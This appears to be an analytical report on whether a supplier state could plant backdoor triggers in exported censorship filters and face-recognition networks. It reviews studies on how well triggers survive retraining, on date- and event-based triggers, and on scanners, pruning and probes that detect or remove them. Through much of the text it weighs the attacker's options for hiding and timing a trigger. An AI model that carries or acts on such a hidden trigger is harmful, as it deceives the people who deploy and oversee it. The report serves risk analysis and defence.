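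Another 3,100 updates on the same material lowered that ordinary trigger's rate only from 20 to 17 percent. Switching to material the model had not seen before then lowered it to 2 percent. The new material also came from failed rather than successful attempts at the tasks, so novelty may not be the whole reason for the drop. Still, this is bad news for someone who plants a trigger in a police or censorship system, because such systems are usually retrained when new faces or new slang appear.

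Having data like the adopter's probably also helps an attacker. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's and the developer's data partly overlapped, ordinary triggers survived 40 percent of the time instead of 20 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and 49 percent instead of 8 in the 3-billion one. A supplier state might guess that its customer is a police force, but it is unlikely to have that force's footage or watch lists, so the results without overlap are the better guide.

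Some ordinary triggers have lasted much longer. Matsuoka describes *BadAgent*, a study of agents with 6 to 13 billion parameters, in which triggers generally still worked more than 90 percent of the time after clean fine-tuning. Half of the earlier fine-tuning data had contained the trigger, which may have fixed it unusually firmly. Zhan and colleagues likewise found that triggers stronger at release survived better, with success rates after retraining ranging from 23 to 95 percent.

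Planting a trigger can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 standard programming tasks before the team planted the trigger and 20 afterwards. A government comparing models would not choose one that performed so badly. A supplier with full control of training could probably avoid most of the damage, since the small models with triggers were about as accurate as clean ones in most cases.

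A success rate of 74 percent is also less useful than it sounds, because a person may have to pass several cameras. If there are five and the results are independent, the trigger works at all of them only about 22 percent of the time. At 20 percent per camera, the chance is about 1 in 3,000. A trigger that works some of the time is more useful against a censorship filter, because someone whose post is blocked can try again. The timing model leaves out these partial successes. It treats a trigger as either working or gone, but most of these triggers ended up working some of the time.

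### Dates and events as triggers

A timed failure needs a signal that arrives at the right moment. In *Sleeper Agents*, that signal was the year, which the prompt had to state. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Sara Price and colleagues removed the need for a stated date by training models to misbehave when given news headlines from after the end of their training data. Tests before release are unlikely to set off such a trigger, because the headlines do not exist yet.

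Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed these triggers more easily than simpler ones, although the difference was smaller in the larger model tested. A supplier faces two further problems. Any later news can set off the trigger, so the failure may begin soon after release rather than on election night. And an adopter that retrains the model on recent material teaches it about recent events, which may then no longer look new.

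A supplier could not rely much on a model's sense of the date either. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models what year it was, and also had them continue phrases such as "In 2027 there" to see whether the next word was "was" or "will". After fine-tuning, both methods gave a year close to the end of the training data, however long ago that was. Telling a model in its instructions that it was some other year changed its stated answer 94.6 percent of the time, but changed the year implied by its verbs only 1.7 percent of the time. A model's stated year can therefore differ from the year its verbs imply, and a supplier would have to know which of them its trigger depended on.

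In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a count instead of a date to activate the backdoor. The trigger did nothing until its signal had appeared a set number of times, then worked about 99 percent of the time on four text-sorting tasks. A model's weights do not keep a record from one session to the next, so the team had to add a separate component to do the counting. They argue that ordinary testing would miss the backdoor before the count is reached. However, an inspector could look for the added component, and an adopter that copied only the weights into its own software would probably leave that component behind.

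*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work from the same year in which fine-tuning a model activates its hidden behaviour. A supplier could use this to sabotage an adopter's system, but the adopter would unknowingly set the date by deciding when to fine-tune the model.

A date is therefore a poor trigger for a timed failure. The supplier can control the timing better with a phrase or image that someone introduces on the day.

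### What inspection can find

The clearest detection figures come from a scanner that Microsoft published in February 2026. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that models tend to memorise the doctored examples used to implant a trigger, and that the right prompt can make them repeat fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger itself. The scanner collects these fragments and looks for phrases that distort the model's behaviour. Its users do not need to know the trigger or its effect beforehand. According to Matsuoka, it detected 36 of 41 models (about 88 percent) whose triggers produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent.

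Microsoft says its scanner needs a model's weights, so it can't check a hosted model from outside. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it may do badly when the trigger is a topic rather than a phrase. Microsoft has tried it only on language models, not on the vision models that match faces. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 unprompted outputs from a model with a hidden obsession with Harry Potter had anything to do with the obsession.

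That study's own method compares the suspect model's internal activity with that of a second model. When the researchers applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, questions on politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out more than any other group. They took this as a sign of deliberate censorship added late in training. A model that failed to notice one political subject might look similar, so the result is some evidence that inspectors could find such a failure in a real exported model, even though the censorship is not a planted trigger.

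In *ToxScreen*, the broadest test so far, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with planted triggers, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that an inspector has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison. The simplest method was to try about 24,000 words one at a time and rank them by their effect. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves, and a real inspector might never think to include it. Three automated searches without such a list never found a trigger.

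Some of the models in *ToxScreen* labelled texts as safe or unsafe, a task close to censorship. In the largest of these, a trigger made 96 percent of harmful texts pass as safe, compared with 8 percent without it. Planting a trigger did not always work so well, and in one 8-billion-parameter model the best result was 15 percent. In another model, 97 percent of randomly chosen words also changed the label, so the true trigger's first place on the list of candidates was not evidence of successful detection.

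This last result would help an accused supplier. Models have many accidental weaknesses that make them misbehave when an odd word appears, and Hughes and colleagues warn that finding one does not prove that anybody planted it. Even a real trigger does not show who put it there. Matsuoka points out that it could come from the original developer, from someone who later fine-tuned or compressed the model, or from an outsider who contaminated the training data. If investigators found the trigger in the file the developer published, they could rule out later changes by others, but not contamination of the training data by an outsider.

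The hardest trigger to find in *ToxScreen* was any discussion of a particular person, which turned the model hostile without requiring a special word. An inspector who does not already suspect that person cannot find the trigger by searching through individual words. A model could be made to overlook only a named dissident in the same way.

In two studies from November 2026, tests for backdoors raised false alarms on clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* presents a test that looks for unusual changes in a model's weights. It flagged every planted backdoor, but also 2 of 6 clean models, because their developers had trained them at a different speed. After a correction, it flagged none of the six. The test needs clean models for comparison, which an adopter may not have when the supplier trained the original. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* describes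 a scanner that needs no comparison model. In a first trial on three altered and five clean models, it labelled clean ones "suspicious".

An adopter can also watch for triggers while the system runs. Cui and colleagues tested a detector against their persistent trigger. It caught 99 percent of the inputs that contained the signal, but also flagged 10 percent of normal inputs. At that rate, a filter that handles a million posts a day would raise about 100,000 false alarms, too many for people to review. Probes, simple tests on a model's internal activity, did very well at recognising when models like those in *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave. Matsuoka cautions that this result may not carry over to other models, or to a trigger trained to get past the probe.

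Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors in some kinds of model that no efficient test can detect. In practice, hiding a trigger can make it less reliable and weaken the model. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to stay close to a clean version on normal inputs, and triggers that switch off a model's refusals then worked only about 9 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent without this constraint. One larger model lost about half its general ability. Triggers that changed the tone of the answers still worked about 68 percent of the time in the models that did not break down.

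A supplier state can run every published scanner on its model and release the model only if it passes. But if the weights are open, researchers can later test the same files with new scanners that the supplier could not have used before release.

### Removing a trigger without finding it

An adopter that only wants a safe system does not need to identify the trigger. The simplest option is to retrain on fresh data, which brought one ordinary trigger down to 2 percent. Nobody has shown that retraining removes a trigger built to persist.

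Another option is pruning, which deletes parts of the model. Hughes and colleagues deleted half of the attention heads, components that control which parts of an input the model draws on. This lowered the success rate of triggers that switched off refusals from 21 percent to about 10 percent. The models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Deleting other components lowered the success rate to 7 percent. For triggers that changed the tone of the answers, pruning damaged the models about as much as it weakened the triggers.

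More specialised methods look better, but the evidence for them is limited. Matsuoka cites targeted latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb a model's internal activity and train it to behave well anyway. This improved the removal of hidden triggers in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes experiments on models that switched from English to French or German at a signal. The researchers could distinguish triggered prompts from others almost perfectly using the model's internal features, and could suppress the switch by turning some of those features off. But they knew the trigger from the start, so the method would be more useful for repairing a model after someone has found the trigger than for finding it.

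### What the supplier cannot know after release

A supplier could repeat all of these experiments on its own copies and still not know the state of the adopter's. At least five things are out of its sight:

- The adopter's training data, which can decide whether a trigger keeps a fifth of its strength or almost none.
- The number of updates. An agency might retrain every month, or install the model and never touch it again.
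- Compression, which adopters use to run a model on cheaper hardware. Its effects are hard to predict. When Hughes and colleagues pruned 90 percent of a model, some triggers worked more often than before, although the model itself was by then useless.
- Distillation. A student model will probably not learn the trigger if the signal never appears in the material that the adopter uses to train it.
- Replacement by a newer model. Hangzhou added DeepSeek-R1 to its City Brain within weeks of the model's release, and a city that can add a model that quickly can probably drop one just as fast.

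Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trigger has an 80 percent chance of surviving each update. The chance that it still works after four updates is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. If there is also a 50 percent chance that the adopter still uses the model, the figure falls to about 20 percent. If all this happened within a year, then under the timing model the state would do better to use the trigger at once, unless exposure would seriously harm the state that used it.

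The example assumes that every update is equally likely to remove the trigger, but the experiments suggest that the risk varies. Repeated training on the same data soon stopped making much difference, while training on new data weakened the trigger far more. The estimate also depends heavily on the survival rate. At 95 percent per update, the final figure would be about 41 percent instead of 20, and at 50 percent it would be about 3.

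The supplier could learn more by testing the trigger on the adopter's live system, but it would have to send the signal. This is easiest with censorship on a public platform, where anyone with an account can post a banned phrase together with the signal and see whether the post stays up. If it does, the platform has a record of a banned post that its filter missed, and its reviewers may look into it. If the post disappears, the supplier has learned little, because a human reviewer or a second filter may have removed it. Testing a camera network is riskier, because someone on the wanted list has to walk past a camera, and the police may arrest them if the trigger no longer works. A vendor that maintains the system on site could test the trigger with less chance of being noticed.

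The adopter might also find the trigger by accident, because triggers are often less exact than their makers intend. Microsoft found that parts of a trigger phrase, in some models a single fragment, can set off the behaviour. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can do so too. In one *ToxScreen* model, researchers had planted a trigger that responded to mentions of Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, up to 97 percent of the time. A filter designed to miss posts about one dissident might therefore miss posts about several others, and the more it missed, the sooner reviewers would notice. Some triggers are more precise. Zhan and colleagues saw no false activations on 100 clean inputs at any stage of reinforcement learning. But a national censorship system may process millions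 of posts a day, so a fault too rare to appear in 100 tests could still occur many times.

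## Face-recognition experiments and what hiding chosen people would achieve

The tests described so far mostly used language models. But to hide someone from an adopter's cameras, a supplier state would have to alter the vision model that matches faces. Researchers have done this in the laboratory with almost no effect on how the model matches other people's faces.

### Networks that fail on chosen people

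In *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023), Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir altered finished copies of FaceNet, a popular face-recognition network from 2015, so that they would no longer match two photographs of a chosen person. Like the police systems described earlier, FaceNet compares faces as lists of numbers. The chosen person needs no special glasses or badge, because their own face is the trigger.

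The team measured how often the altered network failed to match two photographs of a hidden person, using photographs that had not been used to alter it. They also measured its accuracy on everybody else with a standard test of 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of which show the same person twice. They chose ten celebrities, who should be especially easy for the network to recognise, and ran each test 100 times.

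| People hidden | Failed to match a hidden person | Accuracy on other people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | – | 99.35% |
| One celebrity at a time | 97.02–98.31% | 99.25–99.38% |
| All ten at once | 96.39–97.81% | 98.87% |

Hiding all ten people raised mistakes on the 6,000 ordinary pairs from about 39 to about 68. An adopter testing the network would still see accuracy close to 99 percent.

The same study also made the network identify Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person 98.47 percent of the time. A supplier state might use this to let an agent cross a border on someone else's passport.

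Hiding a person seems more likely to work in a police system than merging two people. Police who compare every passer-by with thousands of wanted faces need a strict standard for declaring a match, because otherwise they would get too many false alarms. The network also has to apply a stricter standard on a harder test, where the different people in a pair look alike. On that test, hiding worked more than 99 percent of the time and merging worked 68 to 77 percent of the time.

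These success rates are for a single comparison, though, and a camera network makes many. If each comparison has a 2.5 percent chance of recognising a hidden person, a system that makes 30 independent comparisons in a day has about a 53 percent chance of recognising them at least once. The true figure would probably be lower, since images from the same camera tend to succeed or fail together, but a hidden person who passes cameras every day should expect an occasional match.

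Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025), in *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, found that the alteration was also less effective on several leading systems because of how those systems represent faces. They consider this a weak defence and propose a way for an attacker to overcome it. Retraining may be a bigger problem for the supplier, because developers who adapt a face-recognition network often retrain only its last layers, including the one Zehavi and colleagues changed.

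### How an adopter could find the hidden people

One defence relies on the change affecting only the last layer. Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026) found in *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper, that the earlier layers of an altered FaceNet could still match two photographs of the same person. Their method flags any pair for which the earlier layers and the final output give different results. It needs no clean copy of the network, only a modest set of ordinary photographs.

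They tested it on 1,000 networks, each altered to hide four people. It flagged 92.0 percent of the pairs that showed a hidden person, at a setting meant to flag 0.1 percent of ordinary pairs. At the strictest setting they tried, it flagged 82.1 percent.

This is worse for the supplier than a test that only shows tampering, because it reveals whom the supplier was protecting. If a police force had two photographs of each of 10,000 wanted people, checking one pair per person would produce about ten false flags, along with most or all of the four hidden people. The police could soon separate the real cases from the false ones by checking more photographs of the few people flagged. A government that holds passport and identity-card photographs could extend the search to most of its population, but it would have many more false flags to check.

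Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the method has a serious limit, because it relies on the earlier layers being intact. An outsider who edits a downloaded network may well leave those layers unchanged, but a supplier that trains the whole network does not have to.

The number of people this kind of alteration can hide is also limited. Hiding 40 people reduced accuracy on everyone else by about 3 percent, and in a network that hid 57, the hiding had begun to work less well. A supplier could therefore protect a small group of agents this way, but not a protest movement.

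An adopter can also use a second network as a check. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection on Open-Set Classification* (2024) describes running two face-recognition networks side by side and comparing their results, without assuming that either is free of backdoors. If the second network came from another country, the supplier state would have to tamper with both. This takes more computing power, but it is probably the most practical protection for a government that does not trust its supplier.

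Building the matching network at home would not be enough. A full face-recognition system usually has one network that finds faces in an image, another that rejects printed photographs and other fakes, and a third, the matching network, that produces the numbers used to compare faces. In *SoK*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) tested 20 versions of such a system against 15 attacks and found that a single altered network could compromise the whole system. They studied impersonation, in which an accomplice registers while wearing a special pattern and anyone who wears it later is accepted as the accomplice. They did not study hiding, so their result shows only that tampering with one network can work despite the other stages. The defence they demonstrate works during training, which the supplier controls.

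### What the other channels would still catch

Police seldom depend on faces alone, as the platform in Weiyuan County shows. They may also have phone locations, number plates, informers and officers who review footage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that face matching identifies a wanted person on 90 percent of journeys across a city, while phone location and number plates each do so on 40 percent. If the three methods work independently, the person escapes all of them with probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 3.6 percent, and is identified on about 96 percent of journeys. If a planted trigger cuts the face-matching rate to 5 percent, the chance of escape rises to 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 34 percent, but the person is still identified on about 66 percent of journeys.

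The benefit depends heavily on how good the other channels are:

| Other channels | Identified, face matching at 90% | Identified, face matching at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 5% |
| One at 40% | 94% | 43% |
| Two at 40% | 96% | 66% |
| Two at 80% | 99.6% | 96% |

In the original example, the trigger makes a person more than nine times as likely to avoid being identified, which could greatly help someone who has to cross the city once. It helps a resident much less, because even with it the chance of completing five such journeys without being identified is about 1 in 200.

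The surveillance channels may depend on one another, which could help the hidden person. If police look up a phone's location only after a face match, preventing the match also prevents the phone search. A hidden person can also leave a phone at home and take a bus, but has less control over informers.

The other channels could also expose the trigger. In the example, the face system misses the person while another channel identifies them on about 61 percent of journeys, compared with 6 percent when the system works normally. If police combine their records, an analyst might notice that one man's phone keeps passing cameras that never identify him, and would then have good reason to check the cameras. The trigger could go unnoticed for much longer if agencies keep their data separate, and the person would also be safer.

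Human review is a weak safeguard against missed faces, and it can also fail when an alert reaches an officer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that followed a mistaken face match. Porcha Woodruff, one of those arrested, was eight months pregnant and was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. If a supplier made a model treat an agent's face and an uninvolved person's as the same, a reviewer might not prevent the uninvolved person's arrest.

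### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

A supplier state may want to do more than protect a few people. If facial recognition helps a government prevent protests, weakening it might make protests more likely. The best evidence on this is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of police purchases in China.

The economists collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched these with government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019, which included 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

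Police buy more facial recognition after unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. The economists therefore used weather, which the police cannot control. Certain weather conditions make local unrest more likely, particularly on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. The economists tested whether these conditions led to less unrest in places where the police already had more facial recognition than in places where they had less.

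Increasing the stock of facial recognition by one standard deviation reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. When police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, which suggests that the reduction depended on the ability to recognise people in the footage.

Beraja and colleagues then looked for other explanations. Facial-recognition and other AI contracts with hospitals, schools and similar bodies did not have the same effect, so the effect was probably not just a sign of well-run local government. Past unrest also did not make a place respond differently to the weather.

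However, the one-quarter estimate is fairly imprecise, and the usual margin of error runs from about zero to about a half. Unlike the weather, the amount of facial recognition is a choice, so the places that bought more may have differed in ways the tests missed. In the estimates for cameras and facial recognition together, places with more of both had more unrest in average weather. This may only mean that troubled places buy more equipment, but it shows how hard it is to separate the technology's effect from the reasons for buying it.

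### What the study implies about a partial failure

If the one-quarter figure is right, the effect of bad weather on unrest might rise by about a third in a prefecture that lost its extra facial recognition. But this assumes that losing the technology would undo the effect of buying it, and there are reasons to doubt that.

One is staffing. The study found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying the technology, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. A department that had come to depend on the system might therefore do worse after a failure than before buying it.

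However, people who believe that cameras can identify them may stay at home whether or not the cameras work. If the failure is secret, that fear remains, and so may much of the cameras' effect on unrest. A supplier state that wanted to encourage protest would have to let people know about the failure, which would also alert the police.

The study provides even less evidence about a trigger that hides ten people. It measures how much facial recognition a whole prefecture owns, and hiding ten people hardly changes that amount. Hiding them could still matter if they were organisers, but the study has no data on individuals. Beraja and colleagues also do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. A foreign government that imports the same software may have fewer cameras and fewer trained analysts, and so less to lose if the software fails.

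### The argument that prediction has limits

The political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that AI cannot give a government reliable control over a whole population. Any system that labels people as risky needs a threshold. A low threshold flags many innocent people, who may become angry, while a high one lets real opponents through. They call this the "calibration dilemma" and think better technology will not remove it.

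Their main reason is that serious opponents are rare. Suppose a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will find nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 others. Citizens also change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors. They cite Iran as an example of the limits. Cameras there enforced the headscarf law but did not stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026, and the government survived by using extreme violence.

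The arithmetic is less decisive than they suggest. If the false-alarm rate fell from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the system would flag about 100 innocent people instead of 10,000, and a police force could check those by hand. The argument is stronger where the system has to infer people's intentions, because there may be no reliable sign of them.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of people already on file, which the altered networks fail to do. Their argument gives a supplier state little reason to sabotage a system that predicts who will become a dissident, because such a system may already be wrong most of the time. A trigger would be much more useful to a known dissident who has to get past a checkpoint.

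Their argument is consistent with *AI-tocracy*, because police could reduce unrest without predicting anything well, by identifying people after a protest and frightening others away from the next one. The Chinese data show some benefit from the technology as police use it, and the limits on prediction help explain why that benefit is only partial.

A surveillance system that makes many errors would also help conceal a trigger. Where officers already deal with thousands of false alarms and frequent misses, one more missed face is unlikely to attract attention. But Anastasopoulos and Lian expect such governments to retrain their systems constantly as people adapt, which could remove the trigger.

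### Dangers to the people it protects

A supplier state can choose whom to hide before it releases the model, or it can make the model respond to a signal that anyone can carry. The two methods put the people they hide at different kinds of risk.

Once an adopter has downloaded the model, the supplier cannot change a list chosen in advance, whether to add an agent it recruits later or to remove one who changes sides. If the weights are open, the model also hides these people from every other user, perhaps including the supplier's own border police. Khan and colleagues show that an adopter with suitable photographs can use the model to find out who is on the list.

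The people on the list may not know they are on it. A supplier state could hide a foreign dissident without asking, perhaps with good intentions. If the police found out, they would probably treat the dissident as a foreign agent, and a denial would be hard to believe. Telling the dissident beforehand would give them a choice, but one more person could then reveal the secret under interrogation.

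A signal is more flexible, because the supplier can give it to people it had not thought of when it trained the model. But a visible signal can also expose the people it is meant to hide. If the police learn that the model ignores anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses, they can search for the sunglasses, which would also lead them to people who just bought the same pair in a shop. The police may not need an informer to learn the signal, since *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a technique for detecting networks that respond to a wearable trigger of this kind.

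Stored footage makes both choices more dangerous. Once the police suspected the model and ran their old recordings through a different one, they would learn where a hidden person had been and whom that person had met. Those contacts were never on the supplier's list and may have taken risks because they thought the cameras were not a problem.

How much the police could recover depends on what they kept and for how long. If they had kept the video, they could run a new network on the original images. If they had stored only the lists of numbers that the altered network produced, a new network could do little with them, because the information needed to link the hidden person's images might already be gone. A trigger that stays secret for a year protects a person much more if the police delete footage after 30 days than if they keep it indefinitely.

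This weakens the earlier case for using selective blindness early and often. Each month of use adds footage that the police can search later, so discovery does more harm the longer people rely on the trigger. The exposure cost in the timing model leaves out most of this harm, which would fall on the people in the footage. A supplier state that cared about them would save the trigger for someone who needed to get past the cameras once and would be out of the country before the police searched the footage.

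## Gaps in censorship and what a timed failure would achieve

A timed failure in a censorship filter could let banned material through for a few hours, or at best a few days. The effect would depend on what people did in that time and how the government reacted.

Most of the evidence on how people respond to gaps in censorship comes from China, which censors in two layers. The Great Firewall blocks internet users in China from many foreign sites, including Google, YouTube and the New York Times. Domestic platforms such as Weibo and WeChat filter and delete what users post. An imported model that scores posts would work on the domestic platforms, but the best experiment is about the Great Firewall.

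### What students did with free access

For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018), the economists Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing in November 2015. Of these, 331 already had tools for getting past the firewall, and the economists followed them only for comparison. They divided the other 1,476 at random into four groups:

| | No free tool | Free tool for 18 months |
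| --- | --- | --- |
| No encouragement | 185 students | 313 students |
| Encouragement for four months | 328 students | 650 students |

The tool was a commercial service worth $25 a month that took less than a minute to set up. The encouragement began with two months of newsletters about foreign news sites. Over the next two months, students could win $2.50 in each of four quizzes, whose answers were on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition.

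Only 55 percent of the students who got the tool without encouragement ever activated it. Among students who won a free account with a Chinese video service, 86 percent activated it within a week, so students were not simply ignoring the researchers' messages. Those who used the tool spent their time on sites such as Google, YouTube and Facebook. Fewer than 5 percent of active users regularly read foreign news, and that did not change over the months.

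Encouragement raised activation by 14 percentage points. The newsletters had little effect on what students read, but during the quizzes those who had activated the tool spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the New York Times, compared with about 13 for paying subscribers in the United States. Many kept reading after the quizzes ended, and 23 percent of the encouraged students paid to renew the tool when the free period ran out. The encouraged students knew more about censored events than other students, and their trust in the central government was about a fifth lower. They were also more likely to plan to study abroad, but no more likely to report joining protests.

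Fear does not seem to explain the low interest. The students knew that the service logged their browsing, yet 77 percent of the men and 62 percent of the women used it to look at pornography at least once. Chen and Yang think students underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news, and Yang told the American Economic Association (2019) that people need to be told where to look.

People would not know where to look during a short, unannounced gap in the firewall. If 18 months of free access led almost nobody to foreign news, most people would probably not notice a gap of a few hours. The people most likely to notice already want such news, and many of them will already have a way through the firewall. Announcing the gap would also alert the government, as with failed cameras.

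Major news events mostly made existing readers read more. Encouraged students spent 157 percent more time than usual on the New York Times in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, and 180 percent more when Donald Trump spoke to Taiwan's president by phone. The share of students who visited regularly changed much less.

The lesson applies only partly to a filter on a domestic platform, because when that filter fails, banned posts appear in feeds that people already read. The nearest evidence in the experiment comes from roommates. If one student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, their roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. So some news reaches people who never looked for it, though not most of them. The participants were mostly students at an elite university, and Chen and Yang caution that 2016 and 2017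 were unusually eventful years, so other people at other times might respond differently.

### The day Instagram disappeared

On 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. Users in mainland China could then reach it only through a virtual private network (VPN), which gets past the firewall by routing traffic through another country. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied posts tagged with a location in mainland China and found that about 53 percent of users kept posting.

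One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China in a day. On a forum for Instagram users, people were at one point posting several new VPN tutorials a minute, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people got around the firewall to stay on Instagram.

They had started using VPNs for the photographs, but a VPN also gives access to every other blocked site. Twitter sign-ups from China rose by more than 600 percent that day. The new users mostly followed entertainers and athletes, yet by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also jumped, including pages about the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square. Among the people who had joined Twitter in the week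 of the block, about three times as many as expected discussed the death of the dissident Liu Xiaobo nearly three years later.

Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect". They expect it when censorship changes suddenly, people have no good substitute for what they lost, and the government is unlikely to punish evasion. China slowed Google down for years before fully blocking it in 2014, perhaps to wean users off it without giving them a reason to find a VPN.

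Nearly half the students in the Beijing experiment ignored a free tool because it offered them something they did not miss, whereas Instagram's users had lost something they used every day. A few hours of uncensored posts would be too brief for a habit to form, so most people would lose nothing they depended on when the filter came back.

A failure that blocked popular services would interrupt people's habits and might drive them to VPNs, as the Instagram block did. Much would depend on what they thought had happened, since people who expect a service back by morning have little reason to install a VPN. The government can also respond, and China made VPNs harder to use in the months after the Instagram block.

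### Failing open and failing closed

A planted trigger could make the model give every post a low score, so that the filter lets everything through (failing open), or a high score, so that it blocks everything (failing closed). If the model instead stops producing usable scores, the result depends on whether the adopter has set the surrounding software to publish unscored posts or to hold them until someone can check them. A supplier may not know which, though a nervous censor would probably choose to hold them.

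China had something close to a closed failure on 20 August 2025. From about 00:34 to 01:48 Beijing time, the Great Firewall broke every connection between China and the rest of the world on port 443, which encrypted websites normally use. It did this by injecting forged reset messages, which make computers close a connection (*Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025*, Wu, 2025). Other common ports still worked. CircleID's *China temporarily cuts itself off from the global internet* reported that the disruption also interrupted services that Apple and Tesla run from servers abroad, and found no political event that might explain it.

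Nobody outside the Chinese government has established the cause. Wu found that the forged messages did not match those of any known part of the firewall, so they may have come from a new device or a misconfigured old one. The incident could also have been a deliberate test. There is no sign that an AI model or a foreign government was involved.

A closed failure does not help people who want to share banned news. During a protest it would help the government, which might have wanted to block that traffic anyway. It harms businesses and ordinary users, and the harm would be greater during working hours than after midnight. A supplier state that wanted to help protesters would therefore need an open failure, while one that wanted to cause economic damage might prefer a closed one.

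An open failure, in which banned posts stay up, could also take longer to discover. Users complain within minutes if every post vanishes, but the platform learns of an open failure only when a reviewer or an official sees a banned post, and users who welcome the gap have no reason to report it.

### What a government can fall back on

A platform whose model failed could go back to the methods censors used for years before modern AI, the simplest of which is a list of banned words. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* (2013) describes research by Gary King and colleagues, who found that software was more likely to hold back posts with words such as "masses" or "Xinjiang" before publication. Human censors then made the final decision. King's team called keyword review "highly error-prone", and users often got around it with words that sounded like the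 banned ones. But a crude list that blocks too much may be good enough for a government that needs it for only one night.

Human censors make better decisions but have limited time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform's model normally sends 2 percent of posts to reviewers. If the model fails and the platform tries to check everything by hand, the reviewers' work grows fifty-fold. If the platform instead uses a keyword list to pick out 10 percent of posts for review and publishes the rest, their work grows five-fold, which a large company might manage for a day or two by extending shifts. A smaller state with few or no reviewers could not handle even the five-fold increase.

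Such a state can still interfere with the network. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, from the outage-measurement project IODA, describes shutdowns of varying severity. During the 2022 protests, Iran switched off mobile internet at night for about two weeks, roughly 100 hours in all, and kept fixed lines running to limit the economic damage. During its war with Israel in June 2025, it cut most connections to the outside world for four days but let approved users and services through.

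Governments can shut down the internet entirely without AI, and poor countries do it too. Uganda's regulator ordered mobile operators to suspend public internet access from 6 p.m. on 13 January 2026, two days before a presidential election, according to Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026). Eight days earlier, officials had said that talk of a shutdown was false. Access partly returned on 17 January, after the sitting president won. In March the Republic of Congo lost nearly all its connectivity for about 60 hours, starting on the morning of its election.

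These governments are probably more typical of states that import AI than China is. Laboratory tests give reason to doubt that a trigger tied to a date would work. Even if it did, a filter failure on election night in Uganda or Congo would have achieved almost nothing, because hardly anyone was online to post.

### Iran's shutdown in January 2026

Iran's case gives the best idea of how quickly a government can act and how much disruption it will accept. Protests over prices began in late December 2025 and grew into demands for a change of leadership. *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026) describes changes in web traffic from 31 December that may have come from stricter filtering. On 8 January, traffic from Iran fell by nearly 90 percent between 8:00 and 8:30 p.m. and was effectively zero by about 10:15.

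Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026) describes this shutdown as more severe and more sophisticated than earlier ones. In November 2019 most Iranians could still use the country's domestic network, but this time it went down too, and landlines worked only intermittently. IODA cites a report that the government seemed to have acted in a hurry, because it also disconnected SIM cards it had meant to exempt. Access to approved services began to return around 18 January, and traffic recovered more strongly from 27 January.

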